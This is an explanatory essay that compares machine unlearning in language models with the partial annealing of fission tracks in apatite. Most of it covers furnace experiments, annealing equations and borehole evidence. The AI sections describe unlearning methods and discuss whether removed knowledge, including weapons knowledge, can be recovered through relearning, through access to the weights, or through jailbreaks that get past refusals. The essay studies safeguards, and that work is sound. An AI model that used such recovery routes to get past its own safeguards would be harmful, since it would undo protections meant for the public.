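# Does unlearning leave recoverable traces? Partly annealed fission tracks as a model for knowledge removed from AI systems

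## Fission tracks, unlearning and the question that joins them

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or acquired certain knowledge. Developers use it when a trained model can, for example, reproduce someone's private details or help make a biological weapon. Researchers disagree about how much of the knowledge unlearning removes and how much it only hides, and therefore about whether someone could recover that knowledge.

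When uranium atoms split inside a crystal, they leave trails of damage called fission tracks. Heat slowly repairs the tracks, but geologists can still use partly repaired ones to work out how hot the rock once was. An unlearned model might similarly retain weakened but measurable knowledge. This similarity is a conjecture. A crystal lattice and a neural network share no mechanism, so only evidence from each field can show how far the similarity goes.

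### How crystals keep and lose their tracks

Apatite, a calcium phosphate mineral found in many rocks, contains small amounts of uranium. Occasionally a uranium-238 nucleus splits spontaneously. The two fragments fly apart in opposite directions, with about 170 million electronvolts of energy between them, and leave a single trail of disordered material in the crystal. *Mineral Detection of Neutrinos and Dark Matter. A Whitepaper* (Baum, Stengel and colleagues, 2023) gives the trail's size as roughly 10 nanometres across and 20 micrometres long. That is too thin to see with an optical microscope, so laboratories polish the crystal and etch it with acid, which attacks the damaged material and widens the track until it is visible. Etching works only where the damage is above a threshold. The damage near the two ends of a track is below it, so the visible track is always somewhat shorter than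 the real one.

Heat lets the atoms settle back into order, which is called annealing. A track shrinks mainly from its two ends. With more heating it breaks into segments separated by intact crystal, and finally it vanishes. Geologists express the shrinkage as a reduced length, r, which is the track's length after heating divided by its original length. The shrinkage depends on time, temperature and the crystal's chemistry. Over ten million years, fluorine-rich apatite loses all its tracks at 90 to 110 °C, while chlorine-rich apatite needs 110 to 150 °C. Below about 60 °C, tracks shrink little even over that long. The range in between, roughly 60 to 120 °C for apatite in general, is the partial annealing zone. The equations for the shrinkage come from furnace experiments, but as Baum and colleagues stress, they do not describe the physical process, which is still debated.

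The spread of lengths among partly repaired tracks records a rock's temperature history because uranium keeps splitting and adding new tracks. Each track is shortened only by heat that comes after it forms. All tracks are assumed to start at nearly the same length, though Baum and colleagues note that nobody has physically proved this. A crystal from a slowly cooled rock therefore holds short old tracks and long young ones, while nearly all the tracks in a volcanic rock that cooled fast and stayed cool are long. The number of tracks relative to the uranium content also gives an age.

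At temperatures above the partial annealing zone, tracks heal faster than new ones form, and the old tracks disappear along with the information they held. When the crystal cools again, new tracks build up and date the cooling, but they carry no information about what came before. A record survives only at temperatures within or below the zone, so more heat does not leave a stronger record. Because erasure can be complete as well as partial, the physics does not support a general rule that erasing always leaves something behind.

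### Knowledge in the weights, and reasons to want it out

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on text, shifting the weights a little at each step so that the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next becomes more probable. These steps reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. Developers don't put each fact in a particular place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting knowledge as distributed over many weights, with each fact entangled with others, so that a change aimed at one can damage those connected to it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns policymakers against picturing the model as a database, where someone could look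 up a person's entry and delete it.

Privacy was the first reason to try anyway. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues call that reading unsettled. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the typical claimant as a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them.

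Copyright raises a different difficulty. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or book usually cannot identify the documents, quotations and near-copies, among trillions of training tokens, that allow it to do so. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried collecting passages that match the work's wording, and found that using them for unlearning often suppressed the work only weakly.

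The third reason for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around a refusal with a cleverly written prompt, called a jailbreak. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of test questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It argues that a model without such knowledge would be safer, because users could not extract it even with a successful jailbreak.

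These claimants need different things. A songwriter may be satisfied once the model stops reproducing the lyrics. For weapons knowledge, Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, since a determined attacker may have the model's weights.

### Retraining, and why almost nobody does it

The training data $D$ consists of the forget set $F$, which is to be removed, and the retain set $R$, which is everything else. A new model trained from scratch on $R$ alone cannot have been influenced by $F$, so it serves as the reference model for true absence. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out the standard definition of unlearning, which uses this reference. Training involves chance, so even two runs on the same data give different weights, and the definition compares probability distributions for this reason. Exact unlearning must produce models with the same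 distribution as training from scratch on $R$. Approximate unlearning may differ from that distribution by up to a stated tolerance, under a stated measure of distance.

Retraining from scratch is costly because each run throws away all the earlier training, and many people may send deletion requests, although a developer could handle them in batches. Some early researchers split the training data into shards so that a deletion would require retraining on only a fraction of it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Retraining is feasible at small scale, and experimenters rely on that. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors. They then fine-tuned models on all the profiles, which means giving finished models further, shorter training,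 and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the invented authors exist nowhere else, a second model fine-tuned only on the other profiles makes a clean reference.

Cost aside, retraining is limited because it removes data, and abilities can survive the loss of data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number: a model retrained without it may still produce it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. A reference model will therefore sometimes answer a "forgotten" question correctly, so the goal is not a score of zero. Dangerous knowledge also fits the definition badly, because no one can list the documents that make up "how to build a weapon". For that reason, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set. Most of the field uses it for any change meant to make a model act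 as though some knowledge were absent, and most of the evidence about recovery concerns unlearning in this looser sense.

### What the methods change

The practical methods all fine-tune the finished model. They differ in what the new training acts on.

*Gradient ascent* runs the original training step backwards. Where training lowered the loss on the forget set, gradient ascent raises it, in the hope of undoing the lesson. Writing $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, it minimises

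$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

This quantity has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing it down long after the model has stopped giving the answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that this led to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its output turned to gibberish. *Gradient difference* tries to counter this by minimising the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. The retain term maintains ordinary performance, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

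*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. Let $\rho$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, before unlearning. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. The loss can fall no lower than zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but with a weight of $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero the fading disappears and gradient ascent returns. The fading can be slow, too. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely still receives two thirds of the original push, and one that has become ten trillion times less likely receives about a tenth. Nothing in the formula refers to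 the probability that a reference model would give. NPO slows down, but it has no reason to stop at the level of a model that never saw the data.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, RMU, works inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer $\ell$ and trains the model so that forget-set text $x_F$ produces activations near an arbitrary point, while retain-set text $x_R$ produces the same activations as before. In the form given by *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), with the symbols lightly changed, the loss is

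$$\left\|M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_F)-c\,u\right\|^2+\beta\left\|M_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_R)-M_{0}^{(\ell)}(x_R)\right\|^2.$$

Here $M_\theta$ gives the activations of the model under training and $M_0$ those of the original, $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push activations along it, and $\beta$ (separate from the $\beta$ in NPO) weights the retain term. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Li and colleagues' first version of the method steered activations from "expert" towards "novice", using the difference between prompts that cast the model in each role. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced RMU.

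The remaining family trains the model to give a different answer. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of a hundred phrasings of "I do not know" and trained on those pairs together with the retain set. Other researchers have substituted plausible invented facts. The true answer does not appear in the training objective, so it becomes less likely only because the replacement becomes more likely. These methods resemble safety fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs without aiming to remove the underlying knowledge.

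None of these objectives measures whether the weights still carry the knowledge, so a model can score perfectly on any of them without losing it. Three of the methods change the probability of the true answer, RMU changes the activations at one layer, and the last family trains the model toward a substitute answer.

### Hidden, gone, detectable, recoverable

Suppose someone has written a phone number in pencil on a notepad and wants to get rid of it. Covering the number with a sticky note is suppression, because peeling off the note brings the number back. Erasing it is an attempt at removal, but this usually leaves a smudge. The smudge is a trace, because anyone who compares the page with a clean one can see that something was written there. If the pencil also pressed a groove into the paper, the page has residual capability, because lightly shading over the groove reveals a few digits and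 makes recovering the whole number less work than finding it out afresh. A page can have a smudge without a groove, so a trace doesn't always mean there is residual capability.

For language models, the reference model serves as the clean page. Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge that its weights still hold, while removal eliminates that knowledge from the weights. A trace is any measurable difference between the unlearned model and the reference model that comes from the forgotten data or from the unlearning itself. A model has residual capability if restoring the forgotten knowledge takes less effort than teaching it from scratch. Because that difference in effort is measurable, any residual capability is also a trace, but many traces could exist without residual capability.

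To look for traces, researchers may compare output probabilities or train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the unlearned fact from the model's activations. To look for residual capability, they use a relearning test: they train the unlearned model a little further, ideally on material that does not contain the answers, and see whether it starts giving the answers sooner than a model that was never trained on them.

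Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, shows what a trace can look like. He taught GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model, the birth cities of invented people, and then applied NPO. A model that had never learned about these people gave the correct city an average probability of about one in 8,000. After NPO, the figure was below one in a hundred trillion. Some of that drop was general damage, because probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned about, but they fell further for the forgotten people. The unlearned model's probability is so far below that of a model that never learned the cities that it alone reveals the tampering. A relearning test is needed to find out whether the birth cities will come back.

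Shankar and colleagues place a state between suppression and true forgetting, in which the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but not gone and partial recovery may be possible. If unlearning has a partial annealing zone, this state is the place to look for it. But a geologist who measures a shortened track learns mostly about the heat that shortened it, and the measurement does not restore the track's length. The comparison therefore fits the claim that unlearning can be detected, but separate evidence is needed to show that the lost knowledge can be recovered.

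## Furnace experiments on how heat shortens fission tracks

Geologists can work out past heating from a shortened track only if they know how much a given temperature shortens tracks in a given time. Laboratories measure this by heating crystals in furnaces. Carlson, Donelick and Ketcham (*Variability of apatite fission-track annealing kinetics*, 1999) heated 15 kinds of apatite at fixed temperatures between 75 and 400 °C for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 hours.

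The researchers first erased the natural tracks, which differ in age and history, by keeping the apatite at 425 to 530 °C for at least 12 hours. They then placed the crystals near the core of a research reactor for up to 197 minutes. Neutrons split some of the uranium, which created new tracks of nearly the same age. The researchers heated small packets of different apatites side by side in the furnace, at a temperature that rarely varied by more than 1 °C.

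After heating the crystals, the researchers polished them and put them in nitric acid for 20 seconds. They measured only confined tracks, which lie wholly inside the crystal, because polishing cuts off part of any track that reaches the surface, leaving its full length unknown. The acid gets to a confined track through another track that reaches the surface. One person made all the measurements from coded samples, without knowing the time or temperature of each run. Repeated measurements of the same track agreed to about 0.15 micrometres.

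### What happens inside a track

A fission fragment knocks atoms out of their places in the crystal. It leaves vacant sites behind, and the displaced atoms lodge where no atom belongs. Annealing is the recombination of the two: a displaced atom moves back into a vacant site. Carlson (1990), in *Mechanisms and kinetics of apatite fission-track annealing*, put the length of these moves at a nanometre or less. Strain stored in the damaged crystal drives them, but an atom must first get past its neighbours, and that takes a minimum amount of energy, the activation energy $E_a$. Atoms vibrate harder in a hotter crystal and so have enough energy more often. The Arrhenius law gives the resulting rate:

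$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/RT}$$

Here $A$ is a constant, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero. Because temperature is in the exponent, a moderate change in it greatly alters the rate. In one set of furnace data that Carlson cites, tracks took 36,000 times longer to lose a micrometre at 123 °C than at 258 °C. A short time at high temperature can therefore shorten tracks as much as a very long time at low temperature.

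Shortening also slows over time. In the same data, tracks at 210 °C lost their first micrometre within an hour and needed about 100 hours to lose the second. Carlson explained this by the shape of the damage. He pictured a track as a cylinder about 11 micrometres long with a tapering tip of about 2.5 micrometres at each end. A track enlarged to 100 metres long would be only 3 centimetres wide. Heat removes defects at the same rate throughout, but the defects are most concentrated along the centre line. The lightly damaged outer part soon has too few defects for acid to attack, while the core lasts much longer.

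As the damaged zone narrows, the tips disappear first, so tracks shrink from their ends. By the time a track is down to about 11 micrometres, the cylinder has almost no width left, and small irregularities break it into segments. This would explain why shortening abruptly speeds up in experiments once tracks have lost about a third of their length. Carlson acknowledged that he had no direct evidence for this shape and adopted it as a simplification that reproduces the measurements.

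### One activation energy or many

Rufino, Lixandrão-Filho and Guedes (2023), in *A reappraisal of the principle of equivalent time based on physicochemical methods*, treat shortening as a chemical reaction. If $r$ is the reduced length, then $1-r$ is the fraction of the length that heat has removed, and

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -k\,(1-r)^n.$$

Suppose that $k$ follows the Arrhenius law with a single activation energy. Integrating from $r=1$ at constant temperature then gives

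$$\ln(1-r) = c_0 + c_1\ln t + \frac{c_2}{RT},$$

where $c_1 = 1/(1-n)$ and $E_a = -c_2/c_1$. Rufino and colleagues fitted this equation to the 1999 measurements on Durango apatite, a Mexican crystal that many laboratories use as a standard. The fit gives an activation energy of about 56 kilocalories per mole and an $n$ of about −4. The negative exponent expresses the slowing down: the more length a track has lost, the more slowly it loses the rest.

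Geologists usually draw such results on an Arrhenius plot, with the logarithm of time on one axis and $1/T$ on the other. Each line joins the combinations of time and temperature that produce the same reduced length. The equation above gives straight, parallel lines, so it is called a parallel model. In a fanning model, the lines spread out from a single point. Baum and colleagues note that different slopes correspond to different activation energies, so a fan implies that the activation energy changes as a track shortens.

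Ketcham, Donelick and Carlson (1999), in the third part of *Variability of apatite fission-track annealing kinetics*, suggest a physical reason. A track may contain many kinds of defect with different energy barriers, and those with low barriers heal first. At any moment, only defects whose barriers lie within a band of perhaps 3 to 4 kilocalories per mole are healing at similar rates, since those with lower barriers have already healed and the rest have hardly begun. The furnace data for a single kind of apatite imply activation energies that differ by 10 to 35 kilocalories per mole.

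Carlson had earlier argued that the fan might be an artefact. If shortening from the ends and breaking into segments are separate processes, fitting one equation to both could spread the lines apart even if each process had a single activation energy. In the data he examined, the fan only slightly increased the variation in length that the model explained, from 96.7 to 98.0 per cent. The fan's advantage is clearer in the newer Durango data. Rufino and colleagues report a reduced chi-squared of 2.65 for the parallel model and 1.66 for a fanning model with straight lines. A value of about 1 would mean that measurement error explained all of the misfit.

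### A worked example

Most geological studies now use a fanning model whose lines also curve, the fanning curvilinear model:

$$\ln(1-r) = c_0 + c_1\,\frac{\ln t - c_2}{\ln(1/RT) - c_3}$$

For Durango apatite, Rufino and colleagues give $c_0=-9.449$, $c_1=0.1627$, $c_2=-24.58$ and $c_3=-0.8626$, with $t$ in seconds, $T$ in kelvin and $R = 0.001987$ kcal/(mol K). The fit uses projected lengths. Tracks parallel to the crystal's long axis shorten more slowly than tracks across it, so researchers convert each measured length to the length of an equivalent track parallel to the axis.

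For one hour at 350 °C, the time is 3,600 seconds, so $\ln t = 8.19$. The temperature is 623 K, so $RT = 1.238$ and $\ln(1/RT) = -0.214$. The fraction is then $32.77/0.649 = 50.5$. Multiplying by $c_1$ and adding $c_0$ gives $\ln(1-r) = -1.23$, so $r$ is 0.71 and the track has lost 29 per cent of its length. The table compares this with ten million years at four lower temperatures, for tracks that start at 16.62 micrometres.

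| Heating | Reduced length | Track length (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour at 350 °C | 0.71 | 11.8 |
| 10 million years at 60 °C | 0.87 | 14.5 |
| 10 million years at 100 °C | 0.74 | 12.2 |
| 10 million years at 120 °C | 0.61 | 10.2 |
| 10 million years at 140 °C | 0.42 | 7.0 |

The starting length comes from *Low temperature thermal history reconstruction using apatite fission-track length distribution* (Ding, 2017), which takes 7.31 micrometres as the shortest detectable track length. That is a reduced length of 0.44, so the track in the last row would be slightly too short to detect, even though the equation still gives it a length.

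The hour in the furnace shortens tracks as much as ten million years at about 105 °C. A reduced length of 0.71 could therefore result from either history, or from any other combination of time and temperature on the same line of the Arrhenius plot. Measuring the track more precisely would not show which one occurred, so geologists need other evidence, such as the age of the rock.

The figures also apply only to Durango apatite. Ketcham and colleagues calculated the temperature that would erase existing tracks in thirty million years. They counted tracks as erased at a reduced length of 0.41 because that was the shortest that any experiment had reliably recorded. Their preferred model gives 89 °C for a fluorine-rich apatite from Renfrew in Ontario, 101 °C for Durango apatite and 227 °C for the most resistant crystal they studied, from Bamble in Norway.

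### When the temperature changes

A rock's temperature changes over ten million years, so geologists use the principle of equivalent time to apply fixed-temperature equations to its history. According to this principle, the rate at which a track shortens depends on its present length and temperature, not on its earlier thermal history.

The calculation divides the history into short intervals. At the start of each interval, it computes how long the track would have needed at the new temperature to reach its present length. It adds the length of the interval to this equivalent time and works out the new reduced length from the total.

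Suppose a Durango track spends ten million years at 100 °C and then ten million at 60 °C. The first stage shortens it to 0.74 of its original length. Reaching that length at 60 °C would have taken about 2.9 billion years, so another ten million makes almost no difference. If the order is reversed, the ten million years at 60 °C have the same effect as only about 58,000 years at 100 °C, and the second stage again shortens the track to 0.74. The two final lengths differ by about two thousandths of a micrometre, far less than anyone can measure. A track's length therefore depends almost entirely on the hottest part of its history, and we can work out whether that part came first or last only from a set of tracks of different ages.

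Rufino and colleagues emphasise that the principle is exact only for parallel models, in which every repair at a given temperature has the same activation energy. If the defects in a track have many different activation energies for repair, two tracks may have reached the same length by losing different mixtures of defects. The remaining defects could then heal at different rates, so length alone would not determine how the tracks shorten next. Geologists have known since the 1980s that using the principle with a fanning model is an approximation, but most published thermal histories use this combination.

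To estimate the error, Rufino and colleagues calculated the shortening a second way, by adding up the reaction rate directly along the whole cooling path. They compared the two methods on temperatures that matter for dating, such as the total annealing temperature, which is the highest temperature from which a track can survive in a steadily cooling rock. The methods agreed to within about 1 per cent for parallel models, but differed on average by about 6 per cent for the fanning model with straight lines and 8 to 10 per cent for the curved one. Equivalent time underestimates how much heat shortens tracks, so it gives a higher total annealing temperature. In a rock that cools by 1 °C every million years, for instance, the curved model gives 143 °C with equivalent time and 130 °C with the direct sum.

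These percentages measure the disagreement between two calculations. Rufino and colleagues have not yet derived their reaction rates for the fanning models from the individual repair processes, or tested them by experiment, so the direct sum is not a proven standard either. Carlson tested his own model, which has a single activation energy, against real crystals. He fitted it to experiments at fixed temperatures and then used it to predict track lengths in experiments where the temperature varied. The predictions matched well for tracks longer than about 11 micrometres. So a track's earlier history seems to matter little beyond its effect on the present length, at least over laboratory times and for moderate shortening.

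### From weeks to millions of years

The longest furnace runs lasted 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Ten million years is about 88 million times as long. Carlson called extrapolations on this scale "perilous".

The Durango fits show how much the predicted shortening can depend on the choice of equation. Rufino and colleagues fitted parallel and fanning models with both straight and curved lines. For one hour at 350 °C, all four give a reduced length of 0.71 or 0.72. For ten million years at 100 °C, the straight-line models give 0.89 and 0.86, and the curved ones 0.73 and 0.74, so in this case curvature matters much more than fanning. One hour at 350 °C shortens tracks as much as about 20 million years at 100 °C under the curved fanning model, and as much as about 1.7 billion years under the straight-line parallel one.

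Furnace data alone do not determine which equation to use over geological time. When Ketcham and colleagues fitted the measurements on Renfrew apatite, straight fanning lines matched them slightly better than curved ones. The straight lines give 122 °C as the temperature that erases tracks in thirty million years, and the curved lines give 92 °C. They chose the curved model because it agreed better with tracks from boreholes and sea-floor sediments. Results can also differ between teams using the same type of model. For an older set of fluorapatite data, two teams using straight fanning lines obtained 127 °C and 108.5 °C, largely because they treated measurement errors differently. The geological rows in the table above therefore come from an equation whose constants were fitted to laboratory data but whose form geologists favour because of field evidence.

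To test the low end of the temperature range, Tamer and Ketcham (2020), in *Is low-temperature fission-track annealing in apatite a thermally controlled process?*, made new tracks in four kinds of apatite and left them at room temperature for five periods, from about 39 seconds to 38 days. They etched a length standard alongside every sample to detect very small differences. The tracks shortened quickly at first and then more slowly, and the later, slower shortening agreed with the predictions of the fanning models. The early, fast shortening may have a different mechanism. Tamer and Ketcham ruled out one candidate, radiation from short-lived isotopes that the reactor creates in the crystal.

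The shrinkage continues for decades. Tamer, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Analyst and etching protocol effects on the reproducibility of apatite confined fission-track length measurement*, examined crystals that had come out of reactors between 2 and 43 years earlier. Samples that had been out longer had shorter mean track lengths, with a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres over years to decades.

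These results make it less clear what counts as a "new" track. Carlson and colleagues kept their unheated comparison crystals at room temperature for 415 to 521 days before measuring them, so a reduced length of 1 in equations based on their data describes a track that has already shrunk a little. The error seems to be small for geological purposes. Ketcham and colleagues fitted data for another apatite twice, once with a starting length measured six minutes after irradiation and once with a length measured at least a month after. The two fits gave geological temperatures less than 5 °C apart.

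The larger question is whether one process explains both the furnace and the room-temperature results. Tamer and Ketcham found that when they added the low-temperature data to their fits, the predictions for geological time remained consistent with those from furnace data alone. In *A different take on fission-track annealing in apatite*, however, Jonckheere, Trilsch and colleagues (2026) fitted a fanning model with straight lines to 489 mean track lengths from three furnace studies. Their equation predicts no shortening within a year below 25 °C, which contradicts the room-temperature experiments.

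They propose that a second process, which depends on the logarithm of time but not on temperature, also shortens tracks alongside ordinary annealing. Under this assumption, extrapolating the room-temperature measurements gives 1.5 to 2.5 micrometres of shortening over geological time. The predicted lengths are within about 0.3 micrometres of natural track lengths for three of the four apatites. The exception is Durango apatite, the crystal used in the worked example. Jonckheere and colleagues describe the second process as conjecture and conclude that no simple equation naturally fits both laboratory and geological lengths.

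Radiation may also contribute to the shortening. *Radiation-enhanced fission track annealing revisited and consequences for apatite thermochronometry* reports that, in very old Canadian rocks, the apatite grains richest in uranium and thorium tend to give the youngest fission-track ages. If time or radiation shortens tracks independently of temperature, a geologist who attributes all the shortening to heat will overestimate how hot the rock once was.

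## What boreholes and natural crystals show about partly annealed tracks

No furnace experiment can run for millions of years, so geologists check their equations against rocks that have been warm for that long. Deep boreholes are useful because rock gets hotter with depth. Samples from one hole can have the same origin and nearly the same age, yet have spent millions of years at different temperatures.

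### The Otway Basin wells

The most detailed evidence comes from the Otway Basin in south-eastern Australia, where wells pass through a thick formation of volcanic sandstone. Its apatite came from volcanoes erupting as the sand settled, about 120 million years ago, so the grains contained almost no tracks when they were buried. *Thermal history of Otway basin, Australia* reports that apatite, zircon and titanite from sandstone at the surface all give the same fission-track age, although the three minerals lose their tracks at different temperatures. This agreement implies that the surface rocks have stayed below about 70 °C since they formed, so they show what the deeper samples would look like if nothing had heated them.

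Gleadow, Duddy and Lovering found in *Fission Track Analysis* (1983) that track length and apparent age fall with depth, and that the apparent age reaches zero where the well's present temperature is about 125 °C. The length shrinks steadily from about 15 micrometres near the surface, but the age hardly changes until about 70 °C and then drops steeply. Geologists calculate the age from the number of tracks that cross a polished surface, and shorter tracks are less likely to cross it. But they calibrate the method on standards such as Durango apatite, whose tracks have shrunk by about a tenth, so similar shortening in a sample cancels out.

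An apparent age above zero doesn't prove that any tracks from before the heating survive. Ketcham, Donelick and Carlson give an example based on an earlier equation for Durango apatite. Thirty million years at 108 °C would erase all the initial tracks, but tracks formed during that time would give an apparent age of 5.3 million years. At 118 °C, the apparent age would be under a million years whether the heating lasted 3 million years or 300 million.

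The usual limits of the partial annealing zone come from the wells, and Gleadow and colleagues put them at 60 and 125 °C. At the upper limit, the apparent age reaches zero. The lower limit is partly a convention, because tracks also shorten below 60 °C. Apatite from sediments under the western Pacific, which have probably never been warmer than 21 °C, has a mean track length of 14.6 micrometres, while new tracks in similar apatites measure about 16 micrometres.

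Geologists use the zone to tell whether rocks were once hotter than they are now, as two of the Otway wells show. In Flaxmans-1, the ages fit rocks that are now at or near their highest temperature ever. In Eumeralla-1, some rocks that are too shallow and cool to be in the zone today contain clearly annealed tracks, so they must once have been hotter.

### Reading a thermal history from track lengths

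Heat shortens only the tracks that already exist, so a set of track lengths can show the order of hot and cool periods. Suppose a Durango crystal spends 50 million years at 100 °C and then 50 million at 20 °C. The curved fanning equation from the furnace experiments gives lengths of about 11 to 13.5 micrometres for nearly all the tracks from the hot period, and 15 to 16 for those from the cool one. If the cool period comes first, the later heat shortens all the early tracks to about 11 micrometres, and nearly every track ends up between 11 and 13.5. The oldest track is about 11 micrometres long in both cases.

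Gleadow, Duddy and colleagues (1986), in *Confined fission track lengths in apatite*, compared almost 200 samples from many kinds of rock and found characteristic patterns:

| History of the tracks | Mean length (micrometres) | Standard deviation (micrometres) | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, made in a reactor | about 16.3 | about 0.9 | narrow and symmetrical |
| Rock cooled quickly and stayed cool | 14.0 to 15.7 | mostly 0.8 to 1.0 | narrow and symmetrical |
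| Rock cooled steadily | 12 to 14 | 1.0 to 2.0 | one peak with a tail of short tracks |
| Rock reheated, then cooled | below 13 | above 2.0 | two peaks |

The last row describes only the clearest cases. The two peaks are distinct only if the heating shortened the older tracks to a mean of about 9 or 10 micrometres. After milder heating, the old tracks merge with the new ones into one broad peak. After stronger heating, the old tracks no longer form a separate peak and may look like a tail on the distribution of new tracks. Most reheated rocks therefore show a single broad peak. The fission-track age of such a rock reflects tracks from both before and after the heating, so it does not date any event.

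Rocks that cooled steadily are harder to tell apart by track length. The Alps cooled fast and the ancient interiors of continents cooled very slowly, but both can give the pattern in the third row. To distinguish them, geologists also need their ages, which are about 10 million years for some Alpine samples and about 500 million for some from Western Australia.

Even then, several temperature histories may fit the data, because a short, hot episode can shorten existing tracks as much as a longer, cooler one. More new tracks would form during the longer episode, but the difference may be hard to detect because a sample often provides only about a hundred measured lengths, and even new tracks vary in length by about a micrometre.

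Geologists handle this by inverse modelling, which means testing many possible histories. *AFTSolve* (Ketcham, Donelick and Donelick, 2000) describes a widely applicable version. The user enters known constraints, such as today's surface temperature, and the program generates temperature paths that satisfy them. It divides each path into about a hundred time steps, calculates how much the tracks formed in each step would have shortened by now, and combines the results. Because short tracks are harder to find, the program gives them less weight. For example, a group of tracks at 80 per cent of its original length counts about two thirds as much as a group of new ones.

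The program then compares the predicted age and lengths with the measured ones. For the lengths, it can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The program produces a range of acceptable histories. Ketcham and colleagues stress that this is a statistical search, not a mathematical inversion with one answer.

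Fission tracks can show that a rock was hot twice without showing how far it cooled in between. *Blokelv-1 core Well, GGU 511101, Upper Jurassic Hareelv Formation in Jameson Land* (Bjerager, Alsen and colleagues, 2009) estimates that a sample from a borehole in East Greenland, now at 5 °C, peaked at 100 to 105 °C and began cooling between 58 and 28 million years ago. A later peak of 70 to 80 °C ended between 17 and 5 million years ago. In the preferred history, 600 metres of new sediment buried the rock between the two coolings, but the data do not determine that amount.

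Any error in the annealing equation also affects the histories that an inverse model produces. Ketcham, Donelick and Carlson point out that an older equation predicts too little shortening in cool rock. A program using it can match ordinary natural track lengths only with a history in which the rock stays warm until late and then cools suddenly. A geologist might wrongly conclude from this that erosion had recently removed a kilometre or more of overlying rock.

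### Grains and minerals that lose tracks at different temperatures

The 125 °C limit in the Otway Basin applies to grains of mixed composition. In the Flaxmans well, fluorine-rich apatite has lost all its tracks at 92 °C. Grains with about as much chlorine as Durango apatite lose all their tracks at 95 to 100 °C, while the most chlorine-rich grains still have some above 124 °C. At 110 °C, then, one apatite grain can have no tracks from before the heating while another from the same piece of sandstone has many.

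Jonckheere and colleagues suggest that apatites differ mainly in when their tracks start to fail, not in how fast the tracks shrink at first. In furnace data, tracks in fluorine-rich Renfrew apatite and the very resistant Bamble apatite shorten at the same rate until they have lost about 2.1 micrometres. After that, the Renfrew tracks shorten about two and a half times as fast as the Bamble tracks.

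These differences blur the history if an analyst pools all the grains, but sorting the grains by chemistry makes each group a separate thermometer. *AFTSolve* can model up to six groups at once. The apatites on which its equation is based have closure temperatures from 81 °C to over 200 °C. A closure temperature is roughly the temperature at which a cooling crystal starts to keep its tracks. Tingate and Duddy (2002) used this approach in a basin in South Australia. They measured the chlorine in every grain they had used for ages or lengths, and reinterpreted data that earlier studies had analysed without it.

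Tracks in zircon and titanite survive at temperatures up to 200 to 300 °C, so they can remain after heating that completely resets apatite. Gleadow (1996), in *Fission Track Thermochronology of Southeastern Australia*, describes a hypothetical rock that cools quickly from 300 °C about 360 million years ago, then very slowly, then quickly again between 100 and 80 million years ago. Its zircon has long tracks of similar length, and their age dates the first cooling. Its apatite track lengths have two peaks, with short tracks from before the last cooling and long ones from after it. The apatite's apparent age lies between the two and does not date any actual event.

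### What etching does not show

All these lengths come from etching, which destroys the original damage. Ketcham and Tamer (2021), in *Confined fission-track revelation in apatite*, analysed experiments that followed the same tracks in Durango apatite through several rounds of etching. Natural tracks had a mean length of 9.1 micrometres after 10 seconds in acid, 14.9 after 20 seconds and 15.7 after 30. The acid moves fastest near the middle of a track and slows towards its ends. Geologists usually etch for 20 seconds, when the measured length is still increasing, so the length they report depends partly on when they stop.

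Heating changes how fast acid etches along a track as well as how far. After 10 seconds of etching, tracks that had spent a day at 280 °C were 11.3 micrometres long, compared with 9.9 for unheated laboratory tracks. After 30 seconds, the heated tracks were much shorter than the unheated ones, at 12.9 micrometres against 17.2. Ketcham and Tamer suspect that strong heating in a furnace transforms the core of a track in a way that slow geological heating doesn't. If so, furnace tracks are an imperfect substitute for natural ones even when their lengths match.

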